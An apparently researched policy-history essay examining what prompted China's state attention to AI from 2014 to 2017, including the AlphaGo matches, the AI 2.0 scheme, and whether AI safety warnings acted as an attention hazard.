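# China's state attention to AI, from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

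## The question, and how Chinese policy signals are read

China's government made artificial intelligence a national priority in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leaders turned to the subject again after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and once more after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model in early 2025 that came close to the best American ones. The usual account of the 2017 plan starts in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for officials, according to Ding (2018) in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*.

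The history matters to a dispute about how openly people should discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work a person can. Some people fear the publicity because anyone who warns that AGI would be immensely powerful and might escape human control makes two points, and the first is much easier to take in. A minister who absorbs only that point will conclude that the country should build AGI before its rivals do. *AGI Timelines in Governance*, a strategy paper by people with these worries, lists "Avoid publicizing AGI risk" among the more promising strategies if AGI arrives before 2030, though with a probability of only 60%. The same list recommends building up an AI safety community in China, at 80%.

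Others think that silence would achieve little, because states have their own scientists, companies and spies. Soviet intelligence found out about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, even though it was kept secret from most of Congress. People who hold this view often cite China, which seems to have invested in AI because of a Go match and its own growth targets rather than anyone's warnings.

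### Attention hazard

The fear rests on the idea of an attention hazard, a type of information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. With an attention hazard, the information is already public, and the risk comes from drawing attention to it. Bostrom reasoned that someone looking for a way to do harm faces an enormous search, and that publicly discussing the most dangerous possibilities shortens it. If a country's defence planners talk constantly about viral attacks, they tell an enemy that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives.

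Bostrom did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He argued that clumsy suppression often backfires, because a secret looks valuable to whoever discovers it. He conceded that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he said one likes to believe the opposite. He explicitly left open how common or serious such hazards are. The concept shows that publicity could start a race, but whether it ever did is a historical question.

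His paper also contains a rival explanation of the Chinese case. Bostrom observed, in discussing idea hazards, that demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can prompt others to attempt it. A machine that wins at Go or writes fluent essays is such a demonstration. People can see its importance without reading an essay about it, and the company that demonstrates it may have no interest in safety.

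The attention hazard chiefly concerns the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and organisations, mostly in the United States and Britain, who warn that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Persuasion has always been a large part of their work. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to the community, recalls that for years a job in AI safety usually meant theorising about the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) or trying to get other people to care.

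### How a subject rises in Chinese policy

Two hierarchies govern China, the Communist Party and the state, and the Party ranks above the state. The Politburo is at the top of the Party. Its 24 members are senior officials from the Party, the government and the military, led by the general secretary, Xi Jinping. The State Council turns the Party's line into national plans and directs the ministries.

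Several of those ministries compete over AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) organises research. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and approves major projects, and Ding notes that people call it the "number one ministry". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing and telecoms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. Which of them has the most influence is a good indication of what leaders want from AI at the time. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), MOST led after 2017, the CAC became dominant from 2020 as the Party tightened control of online content, and the NDRC gained ground after ChatGPT, when growth and catching up mattered more. Xi also works through "leading small groups", committees that sit above the ministries and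 coordinate them.

Outsiders track a subject's rise on the Chinese state's agenda through a few kinds of public signal. Five-year plans set the state's main economic aims, and more detailed plans cover single sectors. Each year the premier reads a work report to the national legislature, normally including the growth target for the coming year, and analysts check it for new terms. Li Keqiang first used "artificial intelligence" in the 2017 report. The Politburo also holds study sessions, where experts lecture the leaders. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes these as half-day events held nearly every month on a topic Xi chooses. In DigiChina's *Forum* on one such session, the analyst Paul Triolo says the sessions inform the leaders and let Xi signal to an industry where he wants it to go. The Politburo held a study session on AI in October 2018 and its next one on AI in April 2025. Xinhua's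 *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) carried the readout of the April 2025 session. A readout is the official summary of a meeting, and it is often all the public learns about it.

"AI 2.0", a research scheme put forward by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is the clearest example of an expert proposal becoming a national programme. In July 2016 the government announced 15 science "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding, and AI was not among them. Officials added AI 2.0 as the sixteenth in February 2017, and it became the technical core of the State Council's plan that July. MIIT followed with a three-year action plan and called in 30 leading companies to help set its targets. But policy does not come only from Beijing. Ding points out that the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared,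 and he counts the idea of a single, top-down Chinese strategy among the common myths.

### Three meanings of recognition

The claim that China "recognised" the importance of AI can mean any of three things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that officials listed AI as a useful industry. A 2016 State Council plan for emerging industries placed AI sixth among 69 major tasks, behind rural broadband and improvements to radio and television networks. Such an entry shows that officials had heard of AI and expected it to be profitable, but not that any senior leader had given it serious thought.

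A stronger meaning is that AI became a national priority, backed by money, targets and the leaders' time. The 2017 plan and the study sessions fit this meaning, as does the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the 2025 policy that promotes AI in virtually every industry in China. A government can do all of this while regarding AI roughly as earlier governments regarded electricity. Singer and Sheehan hold that around 2017 Chinese leaders understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as face-recognition cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

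The strongest meaning is that leaders believe AGI could give the first state to build it a lasting advantage over all others. A state that believed this would have reason to treat a rival's progress as a threat to its survival, which is why the belief would make a race so dangerous. Most outside analysts doubt that Beijing holds it. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an essay from early 2025, presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is racing to AGI. It finds the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because the state treats AI as one major priority among many and has set up no central AGI project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, reaches the same view in The Wire China. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AGI has been a state research target since the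 2017 plan.

These distinctions affect what China's example can prove. If the state prioritised AI without prompting from the safety community, then governments can notice a profitable general technology by themselves. That does not show that they would also come to see AGI as a prize by themselves, which is the idea that people who worry about publicity mostly have in mind. The two kinds of interest are still connected, because a country that has built up chips, engineers and data centres for ordinary reasons could quickly turn them to AGI if its leaders changed their minds.

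### A Chinese term with two readings

Much of the evidence for the strongest kind of recognition depends on one expression, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence" and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can mean AGI in the ambitious English sense or, far more modestly, a system that handles many tasks where older systems handled one.

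William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), regard the ambiguity as a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. They added that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. Yet a CSET translator working on another Chinese text chose "general purpose AI" and noted that both renderings are possible.

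Hannas and Chang are probably right about how many scientists use the term, but it is less clear what politicians understand by it. In the best-known case, a Politburo readout in April 2023 endorsed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* for the first time. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, notes that the state-run *Economic Daily* then defined it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which sounds much like AGI. According to ChinaTalk, an article in the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, referred to the same meeting a couple of months later and only contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. Party media often clarify the leadership's wording, but here two official papers gave readers different ideas of what it meant.

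The argument started again in March 2026 over a clause in the new five-year plan about exploring "development paths" for this kind of AI. In a forum thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the first writer read the clause as a commitment to AGI but noted that it took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. One reply said "general-purpose" was the better translation. A later comment said that, under either translation, goals in a five-year plan usually feed into the promotion criteria for provincial leaders, so even a vague clause can affect spending. The English term has no firm definition either. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that Zhu Song-Chun, who heads an institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks most people use "AGI" as a fundraising term. A text that contains the Chinese term is therefore evidence of AGI ambitions only if a nearby definition,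 budget or stated purpose fits that reading.

### Five tests for what prompted the attention

The simplest test of a proposed cause is whether it came before its effect, but the dates in this story are easy to get wrong. Singer and Sheehan date close attention from the top leadership to 2017. Ding, however, lists as a myth the belief that AI planning began with that year's plan, and Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, observe that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. The order of events can rule out a cause but can hardly establish one, since a great deal happened in 2016.

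Officials' own reasons come next, but Chinese officials give much the same reasons for everything. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) quotes the vice minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, who presented the plan as a major step in the strategy of growth through innovation and towards global leadership in science. He could have said the same of a plan for biotechnology. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains that Chinese planners start from one fundamental problem of the age, which at the time was the gap between the nation's material needs and its productivity. They derive every lesser task from that problem, so their documents present any new technology as a way to raise productivity. A reason deserves more weight if it is specific or embarrasses the speaker.

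An idea also needs people or texts to carry it to decision-makers. These may include scientists who lecture at study sessions, professors who advise on drafts, and translated books such as the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some of those who spread the idea of an AI race have no tie to the safety community. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that idea to large American technology companies, which have promoted it in newspaper advertisements and at congressional hearings. A Chinese official who reads that AI is a contest with America may well be getting the idea from those companies.

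The content of Chinese documents is also evidence. The safety community makes some distinctive claims: that a very capable system might resist correction, that nobody yet knows how to align one reliably, and that the result could be human extinction. If those claims appear in state documents, someone involved had read the safety literature. The 2017 plan's promise of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI is too general to count, because the same words could describe many technologies. Ding found a clearer case in a book by the research institute of Tencent, a large internet company. The book discusses in detail the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that AI researchers drew up in California in 2017, but it is not a state document. Even if a state document contains no safety claims, the safety community may still have helped draw the state's attention to AI. People who fear publicity think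 listeners remember AI's power and forget its danger, and officials who did so would produce a document without safety claims.

The hardest question is what would probably have happened without the AI safety community. Ding calls economic benefit the primary and immediate force behind China's AI development, and reports that more Chinese AI companies started up between 2014 and 2016 than in all previous years. Creemers and colleagues add domestic pressures such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. None of this depended on warnings about AGI. But the safety community might have affected China indirectly, through an American company or regulation, without any Chinese official reading its arguments. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* discusses a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety work, made to OpenAI more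 than five years before ChatGPT startled Beijing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that thinking about AGI helped shape the US chip controls of October 2022.

### Limits of the evidence

The Party's archives for these years are closed, and very few people who took part in the decisions have described them in public. The evidence for the "Sputnik moment" is what two advisers said, which Ding took from a newspaper report. Researchers rely mostly on published documents, which were written by many people. Creemers and colleagues compare the 2017 plan to a letter to Santa Claus and think some of its phrases are there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. They also think the plan reflects the interests of MOST, a ministry that was losing influence and stood to gain from a grand programme. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that the drafters themselves might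 admit their target dates were educated guesses.

The plans still deserve attention because officials commit political capital to them and large sums follow. A single phrase is weak evidence, and a budget or a new office is much better. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because civilian documents reveal little about the military, and leaders who did regard AGI as a decisive prize would have strong reason not to announce it.

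## Chinese AI policy before AlphaGo, 2014 to early 2016

China's leaders discussed AI almost two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, though usually as part of a larger subject, such as robots or the internet. On 9 June 2014, Xi Jinping addressed the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's two highest scientific bodies. The Diplomat's *Xi* (2014) reported an audience of 1,300 researchers and noted that Xinhua's website led with the full speech.

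### The "robot revolution" speech

In *在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话*, a very long address to scientists, Xi (2014) mentioned AI in only one paragraph. He described a document he had read a few days earlier, which predicted that a "robot revolution" would be a way into the third industrial revolution and that China would become the world's largest market for robots. Xi said that AI and 3D printing were advancing fast and, along with big data, cloud computing and the mobile internet, were helping to make robots cheaper and better. He added that some AI robots could already think and learn for themselves to a considerable degree.

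Xi went on to ask whether Chinese manufacturers could cope with the competition, and told the scientists that China should improve its robots and capture as much of the market as it could. He then said that there were many other new fields like this one, and moved on. He did not say who wrote the document. The only forecaster he cited was the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, which expected robots to create a market worth trillions of dollars.

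The rest of the speech shows why he was receptive. Xi argued that China could not keep growing by using more resources, because it had more than 1.3 billion people and the whole developed world had only about a billion. He also recalled with concern that the Kangxi emperor had studied Western science in the seventeenth century, at one point for almost two and a half years without a break, yet none of it reached the economy, and China fell behind. New industries offered another chance, since a country that joined early could help write the rules. These arguments apply to AI, but equally to batteries or gene sequencing. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' English summary, *The 17th General Assembly* (2014), opens by describing innovation in general as the source of productivity and national strength.

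### Chips

The largest sum in this period went to semiconductors. In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines calling for chip industry sales of more than 350 billion yuan in 2015 and annual growth of over 20% from then until 2020. That September the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. This was a guidance fund, which invests public money in an industry the state favours, often alongside private investors. Its first round raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion).

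China was spending more than $200 billion a year on imported chips, and the officials behind the fund wanted more of the chips in phones, computers and networks to come from domestic firms. AI was not their main concern, and their reasons did not depend on AGI, but the government was building up an industry that AI would later need. Ding counts hardware among the four drivers of AI development and describes the state's approach to it as catching up, with substantial funding for "national champions". Later rounds of the fund came during the period of American restrictions on chip sales.

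### The Pentagon's Third Offset

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for technologies that would preserve the US military's lead over its rivals. Officials called it the Third Offset. The country had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s to offset the Soviet Union's larger army, and on precision weapons and stealth aircraft in the 1970s. By late 2015 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, was putting AI and autonomous machines at the centre of the effort.

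Chinese military writers discussed the Third Offset strategy widely, and a rival defence ministry's interest in AI gave them a reason to study it, but it is much harder to show that the strategy changed Chinese policy before AlphaGo. China's defence white paper of May 2015 described weapons as increasingly long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned. That fits an interest in the same technologies, but a decade of American drone strikes could also have prompted it. Xi had already mentioned military drones in his paragraph on robots, five months before Hagel's announcement. The Third Offset probably reinforced an existing interest in unmanned weapons, but little evidence from these months suggests that it put AI on the leadership's agenda.

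### Robin Li's "China Brain"

Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, made the boldest proposal of the period. In a speech in the Great Hall of the People on 9 March 2015, a year to the day before AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, he called for a state programme named "China Brain". Li was a member of the national political advisory body, which meets each March alongside the legislature.

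Zhou (2015) reported in *李彦宏吁设“中国大脑”计划 推动人工智能发展* that Li cited the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project as models, saying they had advanced technology and given American industry a lasting advantage. He also pointed out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been supporting military, intelligence and medical uses of AI since 2010, and that the European Union had begun a project to simulate the human brain, with 112 organisations from 24 countries and a planned budget of €1.19 billion. Li said China was only slightly behind in AI, so a national effort could let it move ahead.

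He wanted government departments to provide dedicated funds, though Zhou gives no figure, and to focus on technologies including speech recognition, self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, intelligent drones, and military and civilian robots. He proposed a shared computing platform of several hundred thousand servers that participants could use to train and test their models. He also wanted officials to award support through competition instead of picking the recipients they liked, as they were used to doing. He compared the change to racing horses instead of choosing one by its looks.

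Li's proposal came closer than anything else before AlphaGo to a call for a national AI race, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project strengthens that impression. But the benefits he described were cheaper drugs, better factories, driverless cars and unmanned weapons. He did not argue that a machine with general intelligence would give its owner lasting power over other countries, or warn about losing control of one. He also had a commercial interest. Baidu was investing heavily in AI and had hired Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain project, to run its own "Baidu Brain", so it would have benefited from a publicly funded platform with hundreds of thousands of servers.

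Li seems to have taken some of his language from the leadership. He called AI a chance to "overtake on the bend", an expression Xi had used about innovation nine months earlier, and tied his proposal to the Party's economic work conference of December 2014, which had stressed growth through innovation. The state had said it wanted new sources of growth, and Li presented AI as one. A skilled petitioner frames a proposal in the government's own terms, so it is difficult to judge who influenced whom.

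It is doubtful that the government accepted the proposal. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), a preprint on AI engineering in China, states that the government formally approved a "China Brain" plan. The preprint gives no details, and the claim may come from confusion with China's separate brain science programme. The science megaprojects of July 2016, which left out AI, included neuroscience, as Ding notes.

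### Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus

Two months after Li's speech, the State Council published Made in China 2025, a plan to move Chinese industry into more advanced products. It covered ten sectors, including information technology, robots, aircraft and medical devices, and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Its main use for AI was in running factories. Triolo and Goodrich write that the plan focused on smart manufacturing, robotics and semiconductors, and that AI became a major part of it only later.

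An event for entrepreneurs that year gives some idea of how people in industry understood the plan. In the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's transcript, *创业家思享汇第十一期*, the host opens with the latest *Terminator* film and says that people's ideas about robots seem to contain more doubt and worry than anything else. He then drops the subject, and it has no effect on his argument, which is about the market. China had been the world's largest buyer of robots for two years running, but Chinese firms made only 30% of the robots it bought and imported most of the core parts even for these. Labour was getting more expensive, Germany had its "Industry 4.0" programme, and President Obama wanted robots to bring advanced manufacturing back to the United States.

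In July 2015, AI received its own heading in the State Council's guideline on "Internet Plus", a campaign to connect traditional industries to the internet. It was the last of eleven areas for action, which also included manufacturing, farming and finance. The State Council wanted companies to use AI in smart homes, cars, phones and robots, and hoped to develop a few firms and research teams that would lead the world. This ambition, which many accounts trace to the 2017 plan, therefore predates the AlphaGo match by eight months, although it was limited to a few firms and teams.

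The 13th five-year plan, for 2016 to 2020, treated AI in much the same way, listing it as one possible source of growth in information technology, along with smart hardware, new kinds of display, mobile devices, 5G networks, sensors and wearables. The legislature approved the plan on 16 March 2016, the day after Lee's last game, but the Party had settled its main lines the previous October, so the match can hardly have influenced the text.

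### Where AI 2.0 came from

AI 2.0, the engineering academy's research scheme that later became the technical core of the 2017 plan, is the hardest item to place before or after the AlphaGo match. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and academy member, led the scheme. If he and his colleagues began work in 2015, AlphaGo did not prompt the most important part of the 2017 plan.

One source does point to 2015. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu and Zhu, 2020) calls the national plan the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of China (2015–2030)", although the State Council issued it in 2017. Wu, Lu and Zhu wrote the paper with Pan and others who had taken part in various stages of the plan, so a simple mistake is unlikely. An academy study may have begun in 2015, or the participants may have chosen that year afterwards as a baseline. The abstract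 does not explain the date.

The formal planning started later. According to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the engineering academy held the founding meeting of the project's expert committee on 1 September 2016, almost six months after the match. The science ministry, MOST, had asked the academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy to support Chinese leadership in AI by 2030, following an idea that the country's leaders had approved.

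Pan's account fits a slow start followed by official backing. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) gives no start date, but says the academy had recently expanded its research into intelligent cities, big data, smart manufacturing and related subjects. More than 330 Chinese cities were trying to become "intelligent", in a market worth over 80 billion yuan. One of the five research directions Pan recommends, "cross-media intelligence" (combining text, images, sound and video), goes back to work he and several colleagues published in 2008. So a good part of the scheme's content predated AlphaGo, even if the decision to make it a national strategy came later.

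Pan gives AlphaGo a small part in his explanation of why AI needed a new approach. He argues that AI advances through both research and changes in its surroundings, and that the surroundings always matter more. In his view, the spread of the internet, sensors and big data, along with new demand from cities, hospitals and factories, had brought the field to a new stage. He cites AlphaGo as an example of learning from large amounts of data, just before mentioning Google's use of similar software to save power in its data centres. He wrote after the match and could easily have made more of it. But a scientist who wants funding for his own long-standing research has good reason to present that research as the result of deep trends.

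Pan also quotes Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC in December 2014 that the full development of AI "could spell the end of the human race". He uses it as a further sign of excitement, in a paragraph on how recent breakthroughs had raised expectations for the technology. This is a small example of the selective reading that people who fear an attention hazard expect. It is weak evidence that the warning influenced him, though, because everything he recommends follows from Chinese industry and the academy's earlier research. Pan thought it unlikely that machines would surpass people in general intelligence within the next 60 years.

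The other scientists who wrote the scheme also wanted machines to work with people. In *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) argue that machines, however intelligent, can never completely replace humans, and that designers should build human judgement into AI systems. The scientists closest to the coming national plan did not promise the government an AGI that would decide the balance of power.

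### The plans of April and May 2016

Two plans came out soon after the match. One, issued in April 2016 by the economic planning commission, the industry ministry and the finance ministry, covered the robot industry. Ding reports that it set a target of 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020, which would make China the world's leading manufacturer. Pan puts 2014 sales in China at 56,000, most of them made by foreign companies. The plan was probably not a response to the match, because three ministries are unlikely to have agreed on production targets for an entire industry in a month, and its subject goes back to Xi's speech and Made in China 2025.

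The second document, the "Internet Plus" AI three-year plan, appeared in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo won. It was the first central plan devoted to AI. It aimed to create a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan by 2018 and, as Triolo and Goodrich summarise it, to establish a basic AI industry with world-class companies.

Much of the plan probably existed before the AlphaGo match. The four bodies that Ding names as its issuers, the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC, also led the Internet Plus campaign under the State Council. The plan's title, period and interest in leading companies all suggest that they were carrying out the AI section of the July 2015 guideline, which officials would normally have begun working on within a few months. Agreement between four competing agencies also takes time. No drafting history is available to confirm this, and the match could have sped up the plan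 or persuaded someone to raise its target. That target looks imprecise. The State Council later set a 2020 goal of only 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry, so the four agencies were either counting a much wider range of products or guessing.

### How high AI ranked

By early 2016 AI had a place in several national plans, and at least one prominent businessman had asked the government to treat it as the Apollo programme of its day, but it did not yet have a large state programme of its own. According to Ding, earlier government support for AI had lacked substantial funding and a place among the few explicit priorities in the main long-term science plans. The megaproject list that the government published four months after the match supports this, since it included fields such as quantum communication and cybersecurity but not AI. Officials had presumably chosen most of those fields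 before AlphaGo played, so the list is a fair guide to their earlier priorities.

Inclusion in government plans did not guarantee action. Triolo and Goodrich recall that the government had announced similar nationwide efforts for the "internet of things" in 2008 and for big data in 2013, and that both seemed to fade away among the regulators. The same could have happened to AI in 2016. Baidu and the other technology giants would still have invested in it, but the government might have left the work to them.

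## AlphaGo and the drafting of the 2017 plan, 2016–2017

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing only the fourth game. Every game ended in a resignation. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the winner's prize was $1 million, which Google DeepMind said it would give to charities. DeepMind's founders had links with thinkers on AI safety, but there was no warning about AI in the match itself, in which Chinese viewers saw an American-owned program win at a Chinese game.

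### The reaction to the Seoul match

Go is more than 2,500 years old, and in ancient China it was one of four arts that every scholar had to master. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had trained as an AI researcher, explains in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that programmers found Go so hard because its possible positions outnumber the atoms in the known universe, even though its basic rules fit into nine sentences. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had relied largely on special hardware to generate and evaluate positions at great speed, an approach that does not work for Go.

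AlphaGo used neural networks, software that learns from examples. One kind suggested promising moves and another estimated which side was winning, so the program had to search only a small part of the possible continuations. It improved by playing against itself. The news site Quartz recalled that in 2014 people still expected such a program to be ten years away. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called the victory the field's highest accomplishment to date.

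Accounts of the Chinese reaction often give an audience of 280 million, a number that comes from Kai-Fu Lee. He wrote that the five games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, about a fifth of the population. Where he gives the figure, he does not explain how the viewers were counted, or whether a person who watched all five games counts once or five times. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* gives the total audience as more than 280 million "mostly Chinese viewers", which is a smaller claim about the Chinese audience. The match was certainly popular in China, but the figure is too uncertain to show how popular.

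Search data is better evidence. Ding cites a report by the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research body, which found that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" rose more sharply just after AlphaGo's victory than at any other time in 2016. But those searches came from the public, so they show little about ministers' attention to AI.

The armed forces left a clearer record. In April 2016, about a month after the match, military thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, took part in a workshop on the match and what it meant for command and decision-making. It was one of several high-level seminars on AlphaGo. The military interest is understandable, because a Go program chooses moves over a long contest against an opponent trying to defeat it, which is much closer to a commander's work than recognising faces is.

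The 2017 plan also covers this subject. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military who wrote part of the commentary by Creemers and colleagues, notes that the drafters wanted AI to provide "powerful support" for command decisions and war-gaming. This makes a link between the workshop and the plan plausible. But the military was interested in automation before the match, and command decisions were one item in a plan that also covered hospitals, farms and pensions.

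### The match in Wuzhen

In May 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo played 19-year-old Ke Jie, the world's top player, in Wuzhen, the town in Zhejiang province where the government holds its annual internet conference. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that Ke had at first declined to play and would win $1.5 million if he beat the program. Before the first game he wrote a letter saying "the future belongs to AI". He lost all three games, the last on 27 May.

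Few people in China could watch live. Neither China Central Television, the state broadcaster, nor the video site Youku showed the first game, and fans had to follow it through smaller channels. Ding writes that the government banned outlets from covering the match, while Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) describes a block on live coverage. The Axios account fits the other evidence better, because a Reuters story carried by Fortune (2017) found that local news outlets and social media reported the match widely. The story also says that DeepMind streamed the games in Mandarin on YouTube, which China blocks.

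Ding suggests that officials wanted to protect national pride. They may also have wanted to deny publicity to Google, whose main services China had blocked for years. Neither motive shows how important officials thought AI was. Different parts of the state also treated the event differently, as the Zhejiang provincial government's sports bureau helped stage it while national television ignored it.

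The mood in Wuzhen was fairly cheerful. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, published about a week after Ke's match, a local Go teacher named Qian says he no longer cares about the results and is thinking about how AI could help his pupils. The article also mentions that China had added AI to its national innovation strategy to 2030 earlier that year, so officials had made one of their main decisions before the match.

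### Where the "Sputnik moment" comes from

The phrase has two main sources. In July 2017, the week the government released the plan, Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* reported the views of two unnamed professors who had advised officials on AI. Kai-Fu Lee used the same comparison in his book the following year.

Other writers have retold the professors' claim differently. In Quartz's version, the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world’s first AI* (2017) reports the professors as saying that both matches spurred politicians to invest. Ding links the remark only to Lee Sedol's defeat and writes that this defeat led officials to reconsider their AI strategy immediately. All three accounts rest on one newspaper interview, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The interview is useful because the professors had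 worked with the officials they described, but nobody can check which meetings they attended.

Kai-Fu Lee emphasizes the Ke Jie match in his account. He opens with Ke slumped in his chair in May 2017, describes looking out over Beijing's technology district during the match, and points out that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke's last game. Lee dates the start of China's "artificial intelligence fever" to March 2016 and writes that AlphaGo's "victories", in the plural, became the Sputnik moment, though a reader could easily conclude from his emphasis on Ke that Ke's defeat caused the plan. He says the excitement fell somewhat short of America's reaction to Sputnik but spurred on the technology community. Lee knew that community well, but as an investor in Beijing he also had reason to describe its prospects dramatically.

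Others added to the story as they repeated it. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that after Ke's defeat the government "mobilized the nation" to dominate AI. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further, crediting Kai-Fu Lee's book with the claim that everything began with Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat of the world's Go champion, after which Xi set the targets for 2020 and 2025. In his passage on the matches, Lee attributes the plan to the central government and does not mention Xi.

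### The order of events

The dates are good enough to rule out one version of the story.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| April 2016 | Military workshop on AlphaGo and command decisions |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue the "Internet Plus" AI three-year plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science megaprojects, without AI |
| 1 September 2016 | Experts meet to plan an AI strategy to 2030, which MOST has commissioned |
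| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | Premier Li Keqiang names AI in his work report |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen |
| 29 June 2017 | The science minister says a national AI strategy will appear soon |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The government releases the plan |

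Ke Jie's defeat came far too late to start the drafting. By then the Chinese Academy of Engineering had been working on the strategy for almost nine months, and AI had already become a megaproject. *China intending to take lead with national AI plan* (Ma and Zhang, 2017) reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, described the coming plan in some detail on 29 June, including core research projects, more money for training, and faster use of AI in education, healthcare and security. The State Council completed the text six weeks after Ke's last game. In that time officials could have revised a few sentences or brought forward the release, but they could hardly have devised a national strategy.

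Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to have prompted the strategy. His last game was five and a half months before the experts' meeting, and MOST must have commissioned the strategy somewhat before they met. Officials therefore had the spring and summer of 2016 to react, consult the academy and obtain the leaders' approval.

The megaproject list fits this timing, but if the match made officials reconsider immediately, it is odd that they left AI off a list they published four months later. They may have settled the list before March, or the reconsideration may have taken longer than the professors' account implies. Within seven months of publishing the list, officials had reopened it to add AI alone. *Swarms at War*, a RealClearDefense article on Chinese military AI, cites a MOST notice of 16 February 2017 on the new AI roadmap. Someone senior had evidently decided that AI could not wait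 for the next round of planning.

The promotion may have mattered less than it seems. Ding mentions a cynical view that megaprojects merely repackage programmes that MOST and other agencies already run. Even so, AI had never held this rank before, and the change came after the Seoul match.

Other pressures were also pushing officials towards AI in those months.

### The American reports

In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI, which argued that machine learning would transform both the economy and national security. In a *Foreign Policy* essay, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania argue that the Chinese drafters copied these reports. They find the Chinese plan's checklist "strikingly similar" to the American proposals and call the resemblance a heartfelt compliment to the Americans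 who wrote them.

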